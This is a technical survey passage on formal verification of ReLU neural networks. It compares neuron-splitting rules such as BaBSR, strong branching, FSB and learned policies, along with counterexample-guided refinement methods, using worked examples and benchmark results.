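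### Evidence from ReLU splitting

Several other differences make it risky to apply Ladner and Althoff's ranking to ReLU splits. A higher-order polynomial reduces an error gradually and leaves a single problem to solve. A split removes the neuron's error at once, but it adds a condition on the inputs and doubles the number of subproblems. Ladner and Althoff also measured the area of the output set, which counts looseness in every direction, but an error can widen the output without affecting the proof, as in the four-ReLU network. Finally, their networks had random weights, and training can greatly change how errors spread.

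Sensitivity at a single point is also less reliable for ReLUs than for sigmoids, because a ReLU's derivative is zero wherever the neuron is inactive, while a sigmoid's is never zero. In the four-ReLU network, x₄₂ causes DeepPoly's failure, but it is inactive at (1, −1), the input where the bound is lowest. Its local sensitivity there is 0, so multiplying it by any error also gives 0. The output coefficient A avoids this problem because it comes from the relaxed network and covers the whole region.

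DeepSplit's direct score for a ReLU is gap times sensitivity, counting only errors that hurt the property. In its ablation on ReLU splitting, adding the indirect term to this score cut the number of branches by a factor of 20. So even if the product works better than either factor alone for ReLUs, as it did for sigmoids, it leaves out a large part of a split's effect.

Koller and colleagues, who include Ladner and Althoff, have since changed their score for a verifier that does split ReLUs. They argue that the local gradient measures how the output responds to a neuron, but splitting a neuron with a large gradient does not necessarily tighten the enclosure. Their new score instead uses the gradient of the size of the output enclosure. Their verifier matched the best result on four of eight benchmarks from the 2024 verification competition, but it also includes a new way of shrinking the input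 set, so the ranking is weak evidence about the score.

They surveyed existing rules and found little agreement. Some verifiers split the neuron with the largest approximation error, while one by Duong and colleagues (2023) splits the least unstable neuron. Both choices can be reasonable. Splitting a neuron with a large error could improve precision a lot, and splitting a nearly stable neuron may leave one of the two cases so small that the verifier can close it quickly.

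Recent work treats BaBSR mostly as a first filter. *Closing the Loop* describes its scores as quick to compute but coarse approximations of the real improvement. Davis and colleagues use them in α,β-CROWN to shortlist neurons to examine more closely, because a neuron that looks promising from its current bounds can lead to little progress later in the search. *Learning to Split* (2025) replaced the formula with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which solved more problems than Marabou's built-in rules, with the clearest advantage on harder problems.

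## Trial splits and learned predictions of their effect

A score predicts how much a split would improve the bound. A verifier can also measure the improvement directly by splitting a neuron provisionally, recomputing the bound in both cases and then undoing the split. Full strong branching, a rule from integer programming, does this for every unstable neuron and then splits the one that improved the bound most. Because a split makes the neuron exact, the improvement measures how much that neuron's imprecision contributed to the failed proof.

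### Strong branching

A trial produces two new bounds, which the verifier has to combine into one number. Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, use the average improvement as a fraction of the largest useful one. If the current lower bound on the margin is L, which is negative, and the two cases have bounds L₁ and L₂, the measure is

m = (min(L₁, 0) + min(L₂, 0) − 2L)/(−2L).

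It equals 1 if the split proves both cases and 0 if neither bound improves. The formula takes the minimum with 0 because raising a bound is useless once it has proved its case. Another option is to look only at the worse of the two bounds.

In the four-ReLU network, DeepPoly's bound is −2. Splitting x₄₂ raises it to 0 in both cases, so m = 1. Splitting x₁₁ gives 0 and −2, so m = ½, and the worse bound does not improve. The result of a trial also depends on the bounding method. If the method ignores the condition x₃₂ ≥ 0, splitting x₄₂ also gives 0 and −2, so both neurons have m = ½.

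Full strong branching takes 2k bound computations per decision when k neurons are unstable. The smallest CIFAR-10 network in Lu and Kumar's experiments has 3,172 ReLUs, of which about 1,300 are typically unstable, so choosing one neuron would mean solving 2,600 linear programs. When Lu and Kumar generated training data, they tried only about 140 neurons per decision, and each decision still took roughly 200 seconds. At that speed, trying all 1,300 would take about half an hour, and a proof with 250 splits would need more than five days just to choose the neurons. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) calls direct trials infeasible and points to estimates such as BaBSR's instead.

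### Filtered smart branching

*Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) introduced filtered smart branching (FSB), which tries splitting only a few promising neurons and bounds the resulting subproblems with a fast method. Each decision has four steps.

1. Compute two scores for every unstable neuron in one backward pass. One is a modified BaBSR score. The other is the largest gap times |A|, counted only for neurons whose upper line the bound uses.
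2. In each layer, shortlist the top neuron under each score, which gives at most two per layer.
3. Split each shortlisted neuron and bound both cases, using the tighter of CROWN and an older method with parallel lines.
4. Choose the neuron whose worse case has the highest bound.

The modification replaces a maximum in BaBSR's formula with a minimum, so an expected loss no longer gets a high score. The 3,172-ReLU network has three ReLU layers, so FSB tries at most six neurons and computes 12 pairs of fast bounds instead of solving 2,600 linear programs.

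The FSB paper compares four splitting rules, including Lu and Kumar's learned rule, in the same verifier and with the same method for bounding subproblems. The test set has 100 properties for each of three CIFAR-10 networks, and a timeout counts as one hour.

| Rule | Base network: seconds, subproblems | Wide network: seconds, subproblems | Deep network: seconds, subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR's score | 823, 146,700 | 524, 67,496 | 234, 15,443 |
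| Modified score | 704, 125,989 | 300, 38,477 | 256, 13,573 |
| Graph neural network | 634, 92,904 | 275, 25,337 | 88, 3,959 |
| FSB | 546, 85,434 | 247, 20,324 | 32, 1,702 |

Comparing the second and fourth rows comes closest to isolating the effect of the trials, because FSB builds its shortlist largely from the modified score. Trials reduced the number of subproblems by about a third on the base network, by almost half on the wide one and by 87% on the deep one. The comparison with BaBSR is a little unfair to BaBSR, since Lu and Kumar chose the perturbation sizes to make each problem hard for it.

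On the deep network, the modified score alone produced fewer subproblems than BaBSR but took longer. It tended to choose neurons in earlier layers, and after such a split the verifier must recompute the pre-activation bounds of more layers. A trial needs these updates to measure a neuron's effect on later neurons, which BaBSR's score leaves out. The FSB paper nevertheless recommends computing the pre-activation bounds only once, before any splitting. On the base network, this raised the average number of subproblems from 56,823 to 97,219 but cut the average time from 384 to 329 seconds.

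A shortlist can also omit important neurons that its scores underrate. In the four-ReLU network, both of FSB's scores are zero for x₄₂, as BaBSR's was, and for x₄₁, the other neuron in that layer. Whether FSB tries the neuron that caused the failure therefore depends on how it breaks the tie.

Integer-programming solvers filter their candidates in much the same way. FICO's Xpress Optimizer screens variables with estimates that take very little computation, then runs strong branching on some of those that remain. It uses the results to initialise "pseudo costs", which help it rank candidates. The verifier Marabou has a related rule, pseudo-impact, which records how effective past splits on each ReLU were.

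### Imitating strong branching

Lu and Kumar train a graph neural network (GNN) to predict which neuron strong branching would choose. A GNN computes a vector for each node of a graph by repeatedly combining information from neighbouring nodes. Here the graph is the network being verified. It has a node for every input, ReLU and output, and each edge is labelled with the weight of the corresponding connection.

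For an unstable ReLU, the GNN receives the pre-activation bounds, the bias and the largest gap. It also receives the neuron's values in the solution of the linear program that bounded the current subproblem, and the dual values, which measure how much the bound would change if one of the neuron's constraints were loosened. Every node starts with a vector of 64 zeros. A forward pass updates the vectors layer by layer, in the order in which a verifier computes pre-activation bounds, and a backward pass then carries information about later layers back to earlier ones. After two rounds of both passes, a small network converts each vector into a score, and the verifier splits the neuron with the highest score.

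To get training data for the GNN, Lu and Kumar ran strong branching on a selection of neurons in 23,881 subproblems and sorted the neurons in each subproblem into ten classes by their value of m. The loss penalises the GNN when it fails to score a neuron clearly above one from a lower class. The loss ignores the order within a class, because many splits help about equally. Generating the data took 200 seconds per subproblem, or about 55 days of computation in total. The trained GNN makes a branching decision on the base network in 0.02 seconds, while solving a single linear program takes about 1.1 seconds.

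It needed roughly half as many branches as BaBSR. On easy properties of the base network, the average fell from 579 to 286, and on hard ones from 2,494 to 995. The share of hard properties that timed out fell from 41% to 22%.

The same GNN also worked on larger networks without retraining. It reduced the average number of branches from 843 to 387 on the wide network and from 417 to 209 on the deep one. However, the GNN, which was trained on CIFAR-10, did not transfer to an MNIST network, where BaBSR beat it on all 20 properties. A GNN trained on MNIST did better than BaBSR.

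Lu and Kumar also trained a version of the GNN without the values from linear programs. On a sample of easy properties, it needed 441 branches, compared with 319 for the full GNN and 641 for BaBSR. More than half of the improvement over BaBSR therefore came from weights, biases and bounds, which the static scores also use.

The verifier still runs some trials when it uses the GNN. After each split the GNN chooses, the verifier computes the actual improvement m. If m is below 0.2, the verifier also tries BaBSR's choice and keeps the better of the two. This matters because the GNN tends to repeat a bad choice on the two new subproblems, which look much like their parent. On the base network, the verifier fell back on BaBSR for 7% of decisions on average, but for 65% on one property.

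FSB needed less time and fewer subproblems than the GNN on all three networks, even though the GNN had been retrained for that verifier's bounding method. Trying splits on a few shortlisted neurons, which requires no training, thus worked better than predicting the effect of splitting every neuron.

*Towards Robust Machine Learning with Graph Neural Networks* (Jaeckle, 2022) applies the same kind of network to bounding instead of branching. The GNN proposes a solution to the dual problem, so a poor prediction makes the bound looser but never unsound. Similarly, a poor choice of split wastes time but cannot produce a false proof.

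### Learning from the whole search

Strong branching judges a split by the bounds immediately after it. *Learning to Split* trains its policy on what happens afterwards. Once the verifier has closed everything below a split, that split receives a penalty:

penalty = (splits actually made in the subtree)/(2ᵏ − 1).

Here k is the number of neurons still undecided before the split, so the denominator is the largest number of splits the subtree could contain. With ten undecided neurons and 31 splits, the penalty is 31/1,023, or about 0.03.

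This division makes subtrees of different depths comparable, but it leaves almost no signal to learn from near the top of the search. With 100 undecided neurons, the denominator is about 10³⁰, so even a subtree with a million splits gets a penalty near zero. The policy probably learns mostly from splits lower down, although early splits affect the total most. In the experiments, the policy did not make the first three choices anyway, because every rule compared used pseudo-impact for them.

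The policy's inputs are each neuron's bounds, several existing scores, including BaBSR's, and the depth of the search. Training from scratch gave no improvement, so the policy first learned to imitate the existing rules. The tests used ACAS Xu, a family of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, with separate policies for safety and robustness properties. On safety properties, the policy timed out on 23 of 170 queries, compared with 25 for BaBSR, 27 for polarity and 63 for pseudo-impact. On robustness properties, it timed out on 122 of 2,970, compared with 144 for polarity, the best of the fixed rules. The gains over the better fixed rules are modest, and transfer to networks of other shapes remains untested.

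### Two neurons that help only together

Even full strong branching, with unlimited time for trials, can miss the neurons that matter. Let x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], and let neurons a and b have pre-activations z_a = x₁ − x₂ and z_b = x₁ + x₂. The margin is

2 + 2x₁ − 2ReLU(z_a) − 2ReLU(z_b).

An always-active neuron can supply the term 2x₁. Since 2x₁ = z_a + z_b and 2ReLU(z) − z = |z|, the margin is 2 − |z_a| − |z_b|, which equals 2 − 2max(|x₁|, |x₂|) and is never negative.

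Both pre-activations range over [−2, 2], so both upper lines are ½z + 1. These lines give |z| ≤ 2 for each neuron, so the lower bound on the margin is 2 − 2 − 2 = −2.

Suppose the verifier splits a. If z_a ≥ 0, then |z_a| = z_a and the margin is at least −z_a, which falls to −2 at the input (1, −1). If z_a < 0, the margin is at least z_a, which falls to −2 at (−1, 1). Recomputing the bounds on z_b does not help, because z_b still ranges over [−2, 2] in both halves of the box. A linear program with triangle relaxations does not help either, because a triangle has the same upper line. By symmetry, the same is true of splitting b.

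| Neurons split | Lower bound on the margin in each case |
|---|---|
| None | −2 |
| a | −2, −2 |
| b | −2, −2 |
| a and b | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

With both neurons split, the margin is 2 − 2x₁, 2 + 2x₁, 2 − 2x₂ or 2 + 2x₂, depending on the case, and it is never negative.

This is because the bound is −2 at every input, but the error comes from different neurons at different inputs. At (1, 1) it comes entirely from a, and at (1, −1) entirely from b. Repairing only one neuron leaves the error at inputs where it comes from the other.

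Strong branching gives both neurons m = 0, so it ranks them below any neuron whose split raises the bound even slightly, and it may split many of those before it splits a or b. BaBSR's quick formula finds the right neurons in this example. It gives both a and b a score of 2, because each has a largest gap of 1 and an output coefficient of −2.

A trial does capture some interactions between neurons. In an example from *Learning to Split*, two neurons have pre-activations 2x₁ and x₁ − x₂, with x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [0, 1]. If the first is inactive, x₁ is at most 0, so the second is inactive too. If the second is active, then x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ 0, so the first is active too. Splitting either neuron therefore fixes the state of the other in one of the two cases, and a trial that updates the bounds will detect this. The paper presents the second neuron as a worse choice on the mistaken ground that splitting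 it never determines the state of the first.

### Looking two splits ahead

Trying every pair of neurons would find a and b, but 1,300 unstable neurons form 844,350 pairs, and each pair requires computing four bounds. Davis and colleagues make two-step trials practical by shortlisting 10 or 15 neurons. After each trial split, a quick rule chooses the second neuron, so the method finds a pair like a and b only if that rule picks the right partner. They use these trials only for the first few decisions, where a bad choice does the most harm, and then return to an ordinary rule.

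In Marabou, Davis and colleagues score a trial split by how many other neurons become stable, rather than by the bound. If p neurons become stable in one case and q in the other, the score is pq/(p + q + 1), which favours balanced splits. For example, nine and one give a score of about 0.8, while five and five give about 2.3.

Two-step trials increased the number of solved problems from 30 to 47 on one Marabou benchmark, built from patterns of neuron activations, with BaBSR as the ordinary rule. On four MNIST networks with 500 problems each, the change ranged from three fewer solved problems to eleven more. In α,β-CROWN, the trials solved only two more problems than FSB across six networks, but verification was 15% to 24% faster on problems that needed splitting. The extra computation is worthwhile only on hard problems. The time for one easy problem rose from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, while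 the time for one hard problem fell from 538 to 66 seconds.

It is less clear that looking further ahead caused these gains, because the method also combines the results of its trials differently from FSB. In an ablation on the activation-pattern benchmark, Marabou solved 36 problems at each of the depth settings 1, 4, 6 and 8; 47 at a setting of 5; and 45 at 10. All of these beat BaBSR's 30, but the number solved did not rise steadily with depth.

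Trials also yield facts that the verifier can use whichever neuron it chooses to split. If another neuron has a non-negative lower bound in both cases of a trial, it is active in the whole subproblem. Using such facts in Marabou cut the time per solved problem by 33 seconds on a benchmark of networks from computer systems, but did not change the number of problems solved on the activation-pattern benchmark. Davis and colleagues did not use them in α,β-CROWN, saying this would be unsound because CROWN's bounds can become looser when pre-activation intervals become tighter. Looser bounds are still valid, though, so a verifier could keep the tighter of the old and new ones. The loosening does affect the trials, since a split can look unhelpful only because it made CROWN switch to a worse line at another neuron.

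### Rules in competition verifiers

α,β-CROWN also won the 2026 verification competition, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. According to *Closing the Loop*, its default rule is k-FSB, which takes the k neurons with the highest BaBSR scores and chooses among them by trial. A small k keeps each decision fast at some loss in the quality of the splits. The default doesn't apply everywhere, because the teams supply their own settings. For ACAS Xu, whose networks have only five inputs, MathWorks reproduces an α,β-CROWN configuration that splits the input box instead of neurons.

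Most of the other teams do not name their rule for choosing neurons. Vibecheck (second place) splits with its own branch-and-bound solver on a GPU. PyRAT (third) splits inputs instead of neurons on small problems, and CORA (sixth) splits inputs and neurons at the same time.

The ranking is poor evidence about splitting rules, because the tools also differ in their bounds, their attacks and the benchmarks they support. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, searches for counterexamples and then runs CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. It finished ninth of 13, ahead of several tools that do split.

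## Marking neurons by comparing an abstract counterexample with a real run

Static scores and trial splits measure a neuron's effect on bounds over the whole input region. Afzal's counterexample-guided method instead starts from a single spurious counterexample and marks the neurons whose values must differ from those in a run of the real network for the violation to occur. The verifier, drefine, then encodes the marked neurons exactly and retries the proof.

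### The refinement loop

The verifier runs DeepPoly once to get an interval and two linear bounds for every neuron. It then repeats four steps.

1. Collect the input constraints, DeepPoly's linear bounds, the exact encodings of all neurons marked so far and the negation of the property, and pass them to a mixed-integer solver.
2. If no values satisfy all of these constraints, the property holds and the verifier stops.
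3. Otherwise, the solver returns an abstract run, which is an input and a value for every neuron that together satisfy the constraints. Run the real network on that input. If the real output violates the property too, report the input as a genuine counterexample and stop.
4. If the real output satisfies the property, the abstract run is spurious. Mark at least one neuron and return to step 1.

In the first round, the relaxed network has only linear constraints. Each marked neuron then adds one 0-or-1 variable. The verifier never reruns DeepPoly, so unmarked neurons keep their original lines.

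### Differences that the violation does not need

Afzal gives an abstract run of the four-ReLU network on the input (0.5, −0.3), where the property is x₅₁ ≤ x₅₂. The table compares this run with the real network's run on the same input and with a third run, which the marking step constructs.

| Neuron | Solver's abstract run | Real network | Rebuilt abstract run |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁₁, x₁₂ | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 |
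| x₂₁, x₂₂ | 0.2, 0 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| x₃₁, x₃₂ | 0.2, −0.1 | 0.6, −0.2 | 0.6, −0.2 |
| x₄₁, x₄₂ | 0.6, −0.1 | 0.6, 0 | 0.6, −0.1 |
| x₅₁, x₅₂ | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.5 |

The real outputs are equal, so they satisfy the property and the counterexample is spurious. Three of the four ReLU outputs differ between the first two runs. Marking all three would add two unnecessary 0-or-1 variables. Marking only the earliest ones, x₂₁ and x₂₂, would not help, because the relaxed network with those two exact still violates the property at (1, −1), where the whole error comes from x₄₂.

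The marking step therefore keeps the input and the violating outputs fixed and changes the values in between to match the real network's as closely as possible. It first gives x₂₁ and x₂₂ their real values, 0.8 and 0.2, which makes x₃₁ = 0.6 and x₃₂ = −0.2. The outputs 0.7 and 0.5 require x₄₁ = 0.6 and x₄₂ = −0.1. DeepPoly's lines allow x₄₂ to range from −0.2 to about 0.53 here, so the violation is still possible without the differences at x₂₁ and x₂₂.

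In the second ReLU layer, x₄₁ already has its real value. But x₄₂ must be −0.1 to produce the violating outputs, while its real value is 0, so the method marks x₄₂. In the next round, the exact encoding makes x₄₂ non-negative. Since x₅₁ − x₅₂ = −2x₄₂, no violation remains, which proves the property.

In this run x₅₁ exceeds x₅₂ by only 0.2, although the relaxation allows a difference of up to 2. The solver can return any violation, so the one it finds need not be the largest.

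### The maximum-satisfiability query

The method uses a maximum-satisfiability query to find which neurons must differ. The solver must satisfy all of the query's hard constraints and as many of its soft constraints as it can.

For each ReLU layer, the hard constraints set the layer's pre-activations to their values in the real run and the network's outputs to their values in the abstract run. They also include DeepPoly's bounds from this layer onwards and the exact encodings of neurons marked earlier. Each neuron in the layer has one soft constraint, which requires its output y to equal its value r in the real run. The method marks the neurons whose soft constraints the solver could not satisfy.

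A mixed-integer program can express each soft constraint with a 0-or-1 variable b. If DeepPoly's interval for the output has width w, the constraint is

−(1 − b)w ≤ y − r ≤ (1 − b)w.

This formula forces y = r when b = 1. It has no effect when b = 0, because y and r both lie in the interval and cannot be more than w apart. Gurobi, the solver Afzal used, maximises the sum of the b variables. It has a built-in way to express such conditional constraints, but the verifier solved 59 more queries with this formula.

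The query minimises the number of neurons that differ from their real values, so a difference of 0.001 counts as much as a difference of 10. If several smallest sets exist, the solver picks one arbitrarily.

### Forward and backward marking

The method also has to find the right layer. Afzal first developed forward marking, which starts at the first ReLU layer. If every neuron there can take its value from the real run while the violating output stays possible, the search moves to the next ReLU layer. It stops at the first layer where some neuron has to differ from its value in the real run.

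Backward marking, a later addition, starts at the last ReLU layer. It sets that layer's pre-activations to their real values and checks whether the relaxed remainder of the network can still produce the violating output. If it can't, the search moves back one ReLU layer at a time until it can, and the query that succeeds also identifies the neurons to mark. On the four-ReLU network, backward marking needs only one query, covering just the second half of the network, while forward marking needs two.

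Given the same abstract run, both searches stop at the same layer. The relaxation is sound, so the real run satisfies all of its constraints. If the relaxed network can reach the violating output from the real values at some layer, it can also reach it from the real values at any earlier layer, by following the real run up to that layer. So there is a single point in the network after which the violating output becomes unreachable. Forward marking searches for this point from the input and backward marking searches from the output. The same query decides both searches, so the marked neurons can differ only if there is a tie.

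The choice between forward and backward marking therefore depends on running time. Suppose the network has n ReLU layers and layer j is the deciding one. Forward marking solves j queries, which cover n, n − 1, and so on down to n − j + 1 ReLU layers. Backward marking solves n − j + 1 queries, which cover 1, 2, and so on up to n − j + 1 ReLU layers.

| Deciding layer, out of 8 | Forward: queries, total layers covered | Backward: queries, total layers covered |
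|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 8 | 8, 36 |
| 3 | 3, 21 | 6, 21 |
| 5 | 5, 30 | 4, 10 |
| 8 | 8, 36 | 1, 1 |

Afzal therefore recommends forward marking when the cause lies in an early layer and backward marking when it lies in a deep one. Since the layer isn't known in advance, backward marking seems the safer default. Mixed-integer programs tend to become much harder as they grow, and none of backward marking's queries covers more layers than the deciding query, which both variants have to solve.

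### Which abstract run the marking rules out

Afzal proves that every round makes progress because the solver can never again return the rebuilt spurious run, shown in the last column of the first table. In that run, a marked neuron receives its real pre-activation z but outputs a value other than ReLU(z). The neuron's exact encoding rules this out and stays in place in all later rounds.

The proof does not cover the run the solver originally returned. In the four-ReLU example, the exact encoding excludes that run as well, because x₄₂ was −0.1 in it, but in other cases the original run sometimes still satisfies the encoding.

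The earlier query x₂₁ + x₂₂ ≤ 2, for which DeepPoly's bound is 3, can be restated with one more neuron, y = ReLU(z), where z = x₂₁ + x₂₂ − 2. The property is then y ≤ 0. The true range of z is [−2, 0], but DeepPoly computes [−2, 1] and bounds y by the lines 0 ≤ y ≤ (z + 2)/3. Suppose the solver returns the input (1, 0) with x₂₁ = x₂₂ = 1.25, z = 0.5 and y = 0.5. On this input, the real network gives x₂₁ = x₂₂ = 1, so z and y are both 0.

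With x₂₁ and x₂₂ at their real values, the upper line allows y to be as large as ⅔, so the violating output 0.5 is still possible and the method marks y. But in the solver's run, y already equals ReLU(z), and the error came from x₂₁ and x₂₂. Encoding y exactly does not exclude this run, so the solver may return it again in the next round. With y exact, an output of 0.5 requires x₂₁ + x₂₂ = 2.5. One of the two can take its real value of 1 if the other rises to 1.5, so the method arbitrarily marks only one of them.

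The result also depends on which violation the solver finds first. Suppose it had returned y = 1 at the same input. The upper line at y is (x₂₁ + x₂₂)/3, so this output requires both x₂₁ and x₂₂ to be 1.5. The method would then have marked those two neurons instead of y. The hard constraints fix the exact output values, although any output above 0 would violate the property.

The proof succeeds only after all three neurons are marked, in any order. Even with x₂₁ and x₂₂ exact, the old upper line at y still allows y = ⅔ when z = 0. If the verifier then recomputed the bounds on z, it would find that z is never positive and y is therefore inactive. Because it keeps DeepPoly's original lines, it has to mark y too.

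### Why the loop terminates

Termination follows from two facts: every round marks at least one neuron, and no round marks a neuron that an earlier one has marked.

Forward marking must mark at least one neuron. If it went through the whole network without marking any, every output of the last ReLU layer could take its real value. The output layer is affine, so the network's outputs would also be the real ones, which satisfy the property. This contradicts the hard constraints, which fix the outputs to values that violate the property.

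Backward marking always reaches a layer where its query succeeds. At the first ReLU layer, the solver's run satisfies the hard constraints, because the affine layer before it is exact and so the pre-activations are the real ones. Not all neurons in the layer where the search stops can take their real values. If they could, the query at the next ReLU layer would have succeeded and the search would have stopped there. If the search stops at the last ReLU layer, assuming that all its neurons can take their real values leads to the same contradiction as in forward marking.

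The second fact holds because the query gives an already marked neuron its real pre-activation, from which the exact encoding produces its real output. The neuron's soft constraint therefore always holds, so the method cannot mark it again.

Stable neurons never need marking, so the number of refinement rounds is at most the number of unstable neurons, though this doesn't limit how long each round takes. In the worst case, the verifier encodes every unstable neuron exactly, and the solver has to solve the original problem.

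### Tests against other refinements of DeepPoly

Afzal tested the method on 11 fully connected MNIST networks with 110 to 3,072 ReLUs, using 100 images and eight perturbation sizes from 0.005 to 0.05. Removing the images that a network misclassified without any perturbation left 8,496 queries. Each verifier had one CPU and 2,000 seconds per query.

The first comparison was with DeepPoly and two methods built on it, kPoly and DeepSRGR. kPoly adds joint constraints on groups of neurons. DeepSRGR, by Yang and colleagues, tightens the bounds under the assumption that the property is false.

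| Verifier | Queries solved | Solved by neither marking variant |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 4,633 | 0 |
| DeepSRGR | 4,687 | 0 |
| kPoly | 4,789 | 9 |
| Forward marking | 5,321 | – |
| Backward marking | 5,380 | – |
| Either marking variant | 5,438 | – |

The thesis says that marking solved everything the other three did, but its own table lists nine queries that only kPoly solved.

The totals are not directly comparable, because those for marking include genuine counterexamples, while the other three verifiers report only proofs. The gain of 805 queries over DeepPoly is therefore an upper limit on the number of additional proofs. The thesis plots the proofs found by marking as a separate curve but doesn't tabulate them.

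Some of the gain could also come from the solver rather than the marking. From the first round, the solver handles all of DeepPoly's constraints jointly, which back-substitution does not. DeepSRGR starts with a similar check, using the tighter triangle relaxation, and then refines for several rounds, but it solved only 54 more queries than DeepPoly. Solving the constraints jointly therefore explains little of the gain, unless the time limit often stopped DeepSRGR before it finished its first check.

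These tests do not show that marking chooses better neurons than another rule would. Showing that would require running the same loop with neurons chosen at random or by a static score, and Afzal made no such comparison. Forward and backward marking cannot serve as controls for each other, because they identify the same layer when given the same abstract run. Backward marking solved 117 queries that forward marking did not, and forward marking solved 58 that backward marking did not. These differences must come from the time spent on marking and from arbitrary choices by the solver, which can lead the two variants to different runs later.

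On the three networks trained for robustness, DeepPoly solved 1,626 of 2,223 queries, kPoly solved 1,635, and the two marking variants together solved 1,818. Marking's gain over DeepPoly on these networks was about the same as its gain overall.

### Tests against complete verifiers

Afzal also compared marking with four complete verifiers, including Oval and nnenum, two earlier entrants in the verification competition. On the machine used for this comparison, the marking variants together solved 5,446 queries, eight more than before.

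| Verifier | Queries solved | Solved by it but not by marking | Solved by marking but not by it |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 6,261 | 1,023 | 208 |
| Oval | 6,195 | 967 | 218 |
| Marabou | 5,235 | 513 | 724 |
| nnenum | 4,766 | 11 | 691 |

α,β-CROWN solved about 800 more queries than marking, and it was faster. Yet marking solved 208 queries that α,β-CROWN did not, and 132 that defeated all four verifiers. Of the 208, 83 came from the three networks trained for robustness, which is 40% of them, although those networks account for only 26% of all queries.

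Running on one CPU seriously handicaps α,β-CROWN, which is designed for GPUs. On a GPU, it might have solved some of the 208 queries within the time limit. The test therefore shows that marking can be useful when only a CPU is available, but it does not show that branch and bound cannot solve these queries.

Many of the 8,496 queries were too easy to test refinement. Afzal therefore repeated the comparison on the 2,362 queries that remained after shared preprocessing, a search for counterexamples followed by a single run of CROWN. On these, α,β-CROWN solved 629, forward marking 573 and backward marking 582. α,β-CROWN's lead over backward marking shrank to 47 queries, so much of its earlier advantage probably came from the preprocessing.

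The marking variants together solved 157 queries that α,β-CROWN missed, while α,β-CROWN solved 201 that both variants missed. Running α,β-CROWN and backward marking side by side, each with the full time limit, would solve 784 queries, a quarter more than α,β-CROWN alone. About two-thirds of the 2,362 queries remained unsolved by any of them.

### Tracing the error step by step

*DeepCause* (Nguyen, 2022) looks for the cause of a spurious counterexample by checking each propagation step of DeepPoly's analysis. It uses an optimisation procedure that searches for a counterexample to identify the step whose abstraction causes the problem. DeepCause then uses a causal measure to rank components by how likely they are to be responsible, and refines the most likely ones. Afzal's query instead finds the fewest neurons that must differ in a given run.

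Nguyen reports that, on every benchmark network tested, DeepCause outperformed both DeepPoly and RefinePoly, which tightens DeepPoly's bounds with a solver. Neither baseline uses counterexamples to choose what to refine, so the comparison does not show how much the causal measure contributes.

*Verification of FNN with Piecewise Linear Activation Functions Using CEGAR* (Link, 2025) starts from the output instead of the input. The analysis uses star sets, which describe points as a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors, with linear constraints on the weights. Star sets represent affine layers exactly, and the method relaxes the ReLUs one neuron at a time. When the final set contains a point that violates the property, a solver looks for a point in the preceding set that the real operation maps to it. If the solver finds one, it repeats the search from that point.

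If this chain reaches the input set, the method has found a genuine counterexample. If the chain breaks off at a relaxed ReLU, the method replaces that step with an exact one, which splits the set into an active and an inactive part, and continues the analysis from there.

For example, suppose the query is x₂₁ + x₂₂ ≤ 2, the method relaxes x₂₁ before x₂₂, and the violating point is (1.25, 1.25). Undoing the second ReLU requires x₁₂ = 1.25. The reachable pairs satisfy |x₁₁| + |x₁₂| ≤ 2, so x₁₁ can then be at most 0.75. At that value the upper line allows x₂₁ to reach 1.375, so a suitable point exists. Undoing the first ReLU requires x₁₁ = 1.25 as well, which is impossible, so the method marks x₂₁.

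If the violating point is (1.5, 1.5) instead, the chain breaks one step earlier. With x₁₂ = 1.5, x₁₁ is at most 0.5 and x₂₁ is at most 1.25. The method then picks x₂₂ to refine first. As with marking, this choice depends on which violation the solver returns. It can also depend on the path the method traces back, because several earlier points may lead to the same later one and the method follows only one.

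Solving a separate problem for every neuron takes a long time, so Link first tries to trace the point back through a whole layer at once. If that fails, a binary search finds the neuron at which the tracing fails. For a layer of 100 neurons, this takes at most eight checks instead of up to 100. The solver's use of exact fractions was another obstacle, because some counterexamples in early experiments had hundreds of digits. Link tried two ways of finding counterexamples with fewer digits, but both slowed the solver so much that verification became infeasible. The final method can be faster than treating every ReLU exactly from the start.

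### Refinement of merged networks

A counterexample can also guide refinement when the approximation comes from simplifying the network's structure. In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019) merge neurons to get a smaller network and pass it to an exact solver. If the solver finds a spurious counterexample, they separate some of the merged neurons. A neuron causes imprecision here because it was merged with others that behave differently, not because its ReLU has a loose relaxation.

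The method first rewrites the network so that raising any hidden neuron's value either always raises the output or always lowers it. This can require up to four copies of each neuron. It then merges neurons of the same type within a layer. If raising these neurons' values raises the output, the merged neuron takes the largest of their incoming weights from each source and the sum of their outgoing weights. The merged neuron contributes at least as much to the output as the original neurons did together, so an upper bound proved for the smaller network also holds for the original.

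In their example, three neurons compute

v₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), v₂ = ReLU(4x₁ − x₂), v₃ = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂),

where x₁ and x₂ are non-negative. The merged neuron computes ReLU(4x₁ − x₂). At the spurious counterexample (1, 0), the original values are 1, 4 and 2, while the merged neuron's value is 4. For each original neuron, the refinement rule multiplies the change in an incoming weight by the change in the neuron's value, and takes the largest product over all incoming weights.

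| Neuron | Largest change in an incoming weight | Change in value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| v₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v₃ | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The rule therefore separates v₁ from the other two. It does not use outgoing weights, which also affect how much the merging raises the output. The outgoing weight of v₃ is 4, so v₃ contributes 4 · 2 = 8 to the excess at this input. If the outgoing weight of v₁ were 2, v₁ would contribute only 2 · 3 = 6, but the rule would still select it. Elboher and colleagues note that one separation may not be enough to remove the counterexample. The loop still terminates, because repeated separation eventually restores the full network.

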